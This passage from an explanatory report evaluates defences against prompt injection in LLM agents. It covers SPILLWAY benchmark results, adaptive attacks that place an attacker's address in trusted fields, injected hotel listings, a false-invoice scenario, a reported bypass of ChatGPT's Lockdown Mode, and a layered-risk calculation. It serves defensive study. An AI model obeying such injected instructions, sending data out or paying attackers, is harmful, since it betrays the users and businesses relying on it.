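SPILLWAY's average gain in usefulness also hides differences between models and tasks. On office tasks under attack, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate rose from 40% to 86%, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 43% to 38%. In the Slack tests, the three models together finished fewer tasks with SPILLWAY than with no defence. A developer should test it on the model and tasks they plan to use.

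#### How far the zero can be trusted

One of the sanitiser's rules looks for the exact wrapper that AgentDojo's standard attack uses, so some of the improvement in task success comes from knowing the test. Real attackers won't use that wrapper. The attack success rate of zero is better evidence, because the target check alone achieved it on Qwen3-8B.

Lim and colleagues also replayed attacks that other researchers' automated attackers had written. None of AutoDojo's 389 attacks succeeded, although the team had used four of them to write its rules. Of 144 attacks the team hadn't used, about 1.4% succeeded. Progent let through 10% to 12% of the 389, which looks worse than its result in *AutoDojo*. The attacks were aimed at Progent, and GPT-4o-mini wrote Progent's rules in this test, so weak rules may partly explain the result.

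PISmith, an attacker trained by trial and error, succeeded in 0.6% of its attacks against SPILLWAY and 6.4% against DRIFT. Under attack, the agent using SPILLWAY finished 26% of its tasks, while the one using DRIFT finished 43%. SPILLWAY is the better choice for an agent that can move money, but a developer might reasonably prefer DRIFT for one that can do little harm.

None of these attackers adapted their attacks to SPILLWAY. An attacker who did would most obviously try to get their own address into a field that the target check trusts. In one test, the attacker sent the hostile emails from their own address, which put it in the sender field. Only one of the 126 attacks worked on the undefended agent. SPILLWAY blocked it, but a single case is very weak evidence. The attack failed partly because the email repeated the address in its body, which a careful attacker could avoid.

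The target check also needs someone to declare which tools act on the outside world and which fields hold identities. The team added several such declarations for *AgentDyn*, the test whose tasks depend on outsiders' instructions. The agent then finished about 45% of the tasks under attack, and none of its actions went to an attacker's target. This shows that fixed limits don't have to make such work impossible, although CaMeL had finished none of the benchmark's tasks.

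### Harm that needs no tool

An attacker doesn't always need the agent to do anything unusual. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a hotel listing containing an injection that makes the agent recommend that hotel. The user asked for a recommendation, so a tool limit has nothing to block. Similarly, a false delivery date reaches the owner's calendar through the tool the task requires. SPILLWAY's target check doesn't cover harmful content sent to a legitimate recipient either.

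A bigger gap is that tool restriction doesn't prevent dangerous answers. If a user asks for instructions for making a weapon, the harm comes from the text of the answer, so taking away the model's email tool makes no difference. For such requests, a developer needs a gate, a model that refuses, or a check on the answer. Tool restriction also can't enforce a rule against a certain model processing a confidential contract.

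Gates can in principle prevent all of these harms, since a model can't repeat a false claim it never read. But they don't protect against inputs they miss. Gates and limits on what the model can do therefore complement each other best in agents that read untrusted content and take consequential actions.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Some products let users restrict tools with a single setting. OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode to business, education and healthcare customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as deterministic, meaning that it doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, reported on its launch in ChatGPT in June 2026, and eligible personal accounts can now use it too.

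The mode mostly closes routes by which data could leave. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page updated in early December 2026, it has these effects:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Images from the web | Not retrieved, though users can still upload and generate images |
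| Downloading files for analysis | Off, though users can still upload files |
| Network access for code written in Canvas | Off, and users can't approve it |
| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | Administrators decide |
| Memory and conversation sharing | Unchanged |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Network access unchanged |

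For example, the mode has the model browse stored copies of web pages. The model can still read a hostile page, but it doesn't contact the attacker's server, so it can't send stolen data there in the address it requests. In terms of Meta's rule, the user keeps untrusted input and private data but gives up most outside communication.

Administrators of managed workspaces need to check the app settings because the mode doesn't automatically turn every app off. OpenAI advises them not to let an app make changes if an attacker might be able to see the result. Even a trusted app can leak data, for example by posting to a page that outsiders can read.

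OpenAI says Lockdown Mode doesn't keep injections out of what ChatGPT reads, so an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still cause an incorrect answer. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that the mode will stop data from escaping. A deterministic limit resists persuasion but can still have bugs. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a flaw, since patched, that let chat data out despite the restrictions.

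Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly to discuss confidential documents loses little in this mode. Someone who relies on deep research would lose that feature, but can switch the mode off for a single chat and keep confidential material out of that chat.

### Three layers and a thousand hostile emails

Suppose the shop's assistant receives 1,000 hostile emails over several years. A gate catches 90% of them, the model obeys 2% of those it reads, and a tool limit stops 95% of the resulting actions. If the layers fail independently, the expected number of harmful actions is

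$$1{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.1$$

The table shows what happens when the shop loses one layer at a time.

| Layers | Hostile emails read | Emails obeyed | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 100 | 2 | 0.1 |
| No gate | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| No tool limit | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| A model that obeys every instruction | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| None of the three | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

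Here the gate matters least, because it lets through a tenth of the attacks while the other two layers let through a twentieth or less. It may also lose the most legitimate work. Suppose the 1,000 hostile emails arrive among a million. With the tool limit in place, the gate prevents 0.9 harmful actions, a benefit of 9,000 if $L = 10{,}000$. At $V = 1$, false alarms on 0.9% of the legitimate emails would cancel that benefit. Without the tool limit, the gate prevents 18 harmful actions, and false alarms would have to reach about 18% of the legitimate emails to cancel the benefit.

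Multiplying the miss rates understates the risk if the layers miss the same emails. The model would obey 20 of the 1,000 emails if it read them all, and the calculation assumes that the gate catches 18 of those 20, just as it catches 90% of the rest. But the gate and the model both judge the text, so a believable pretext may fool both. If all 20 are among the 100 emails that the gate misses, the model obeys 20 instead of 2, and one harmful action gets past the tool limit instead of 0.1, the same as with no gate.

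The tool limit is less likely to share these failures, because it doesn't depend on how the email is worded. But an attacker can request an action the limit allows. A limit that stops 95% of the actions requested in the 1,000 emails would still allow 50. In the worst case, those 50 include the harmful actions requested in all 20 emails that fool both the gate and the model, so all 20 actions go ahead. That is 200 times the original estimate, and no better than using the model alone.

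A false invoice from the supplier's hacked account could do this. It would pass the gate as ordinary business, and the fact that it came from the supplier's account is good evidence that it is genuine. The payment tool can't be removed, because the agent needs it to pay the supplier's bills.

The shop can measure how much the failures overlap by running the same test attacks through the whole system and recording what each layer does with each email. If the model obeys 20% of the emails that the gate misses, the calculation should use 20% instead of 2%. The shop should measure the tool limit the same way, on the actions the model attempts after reading those emails.
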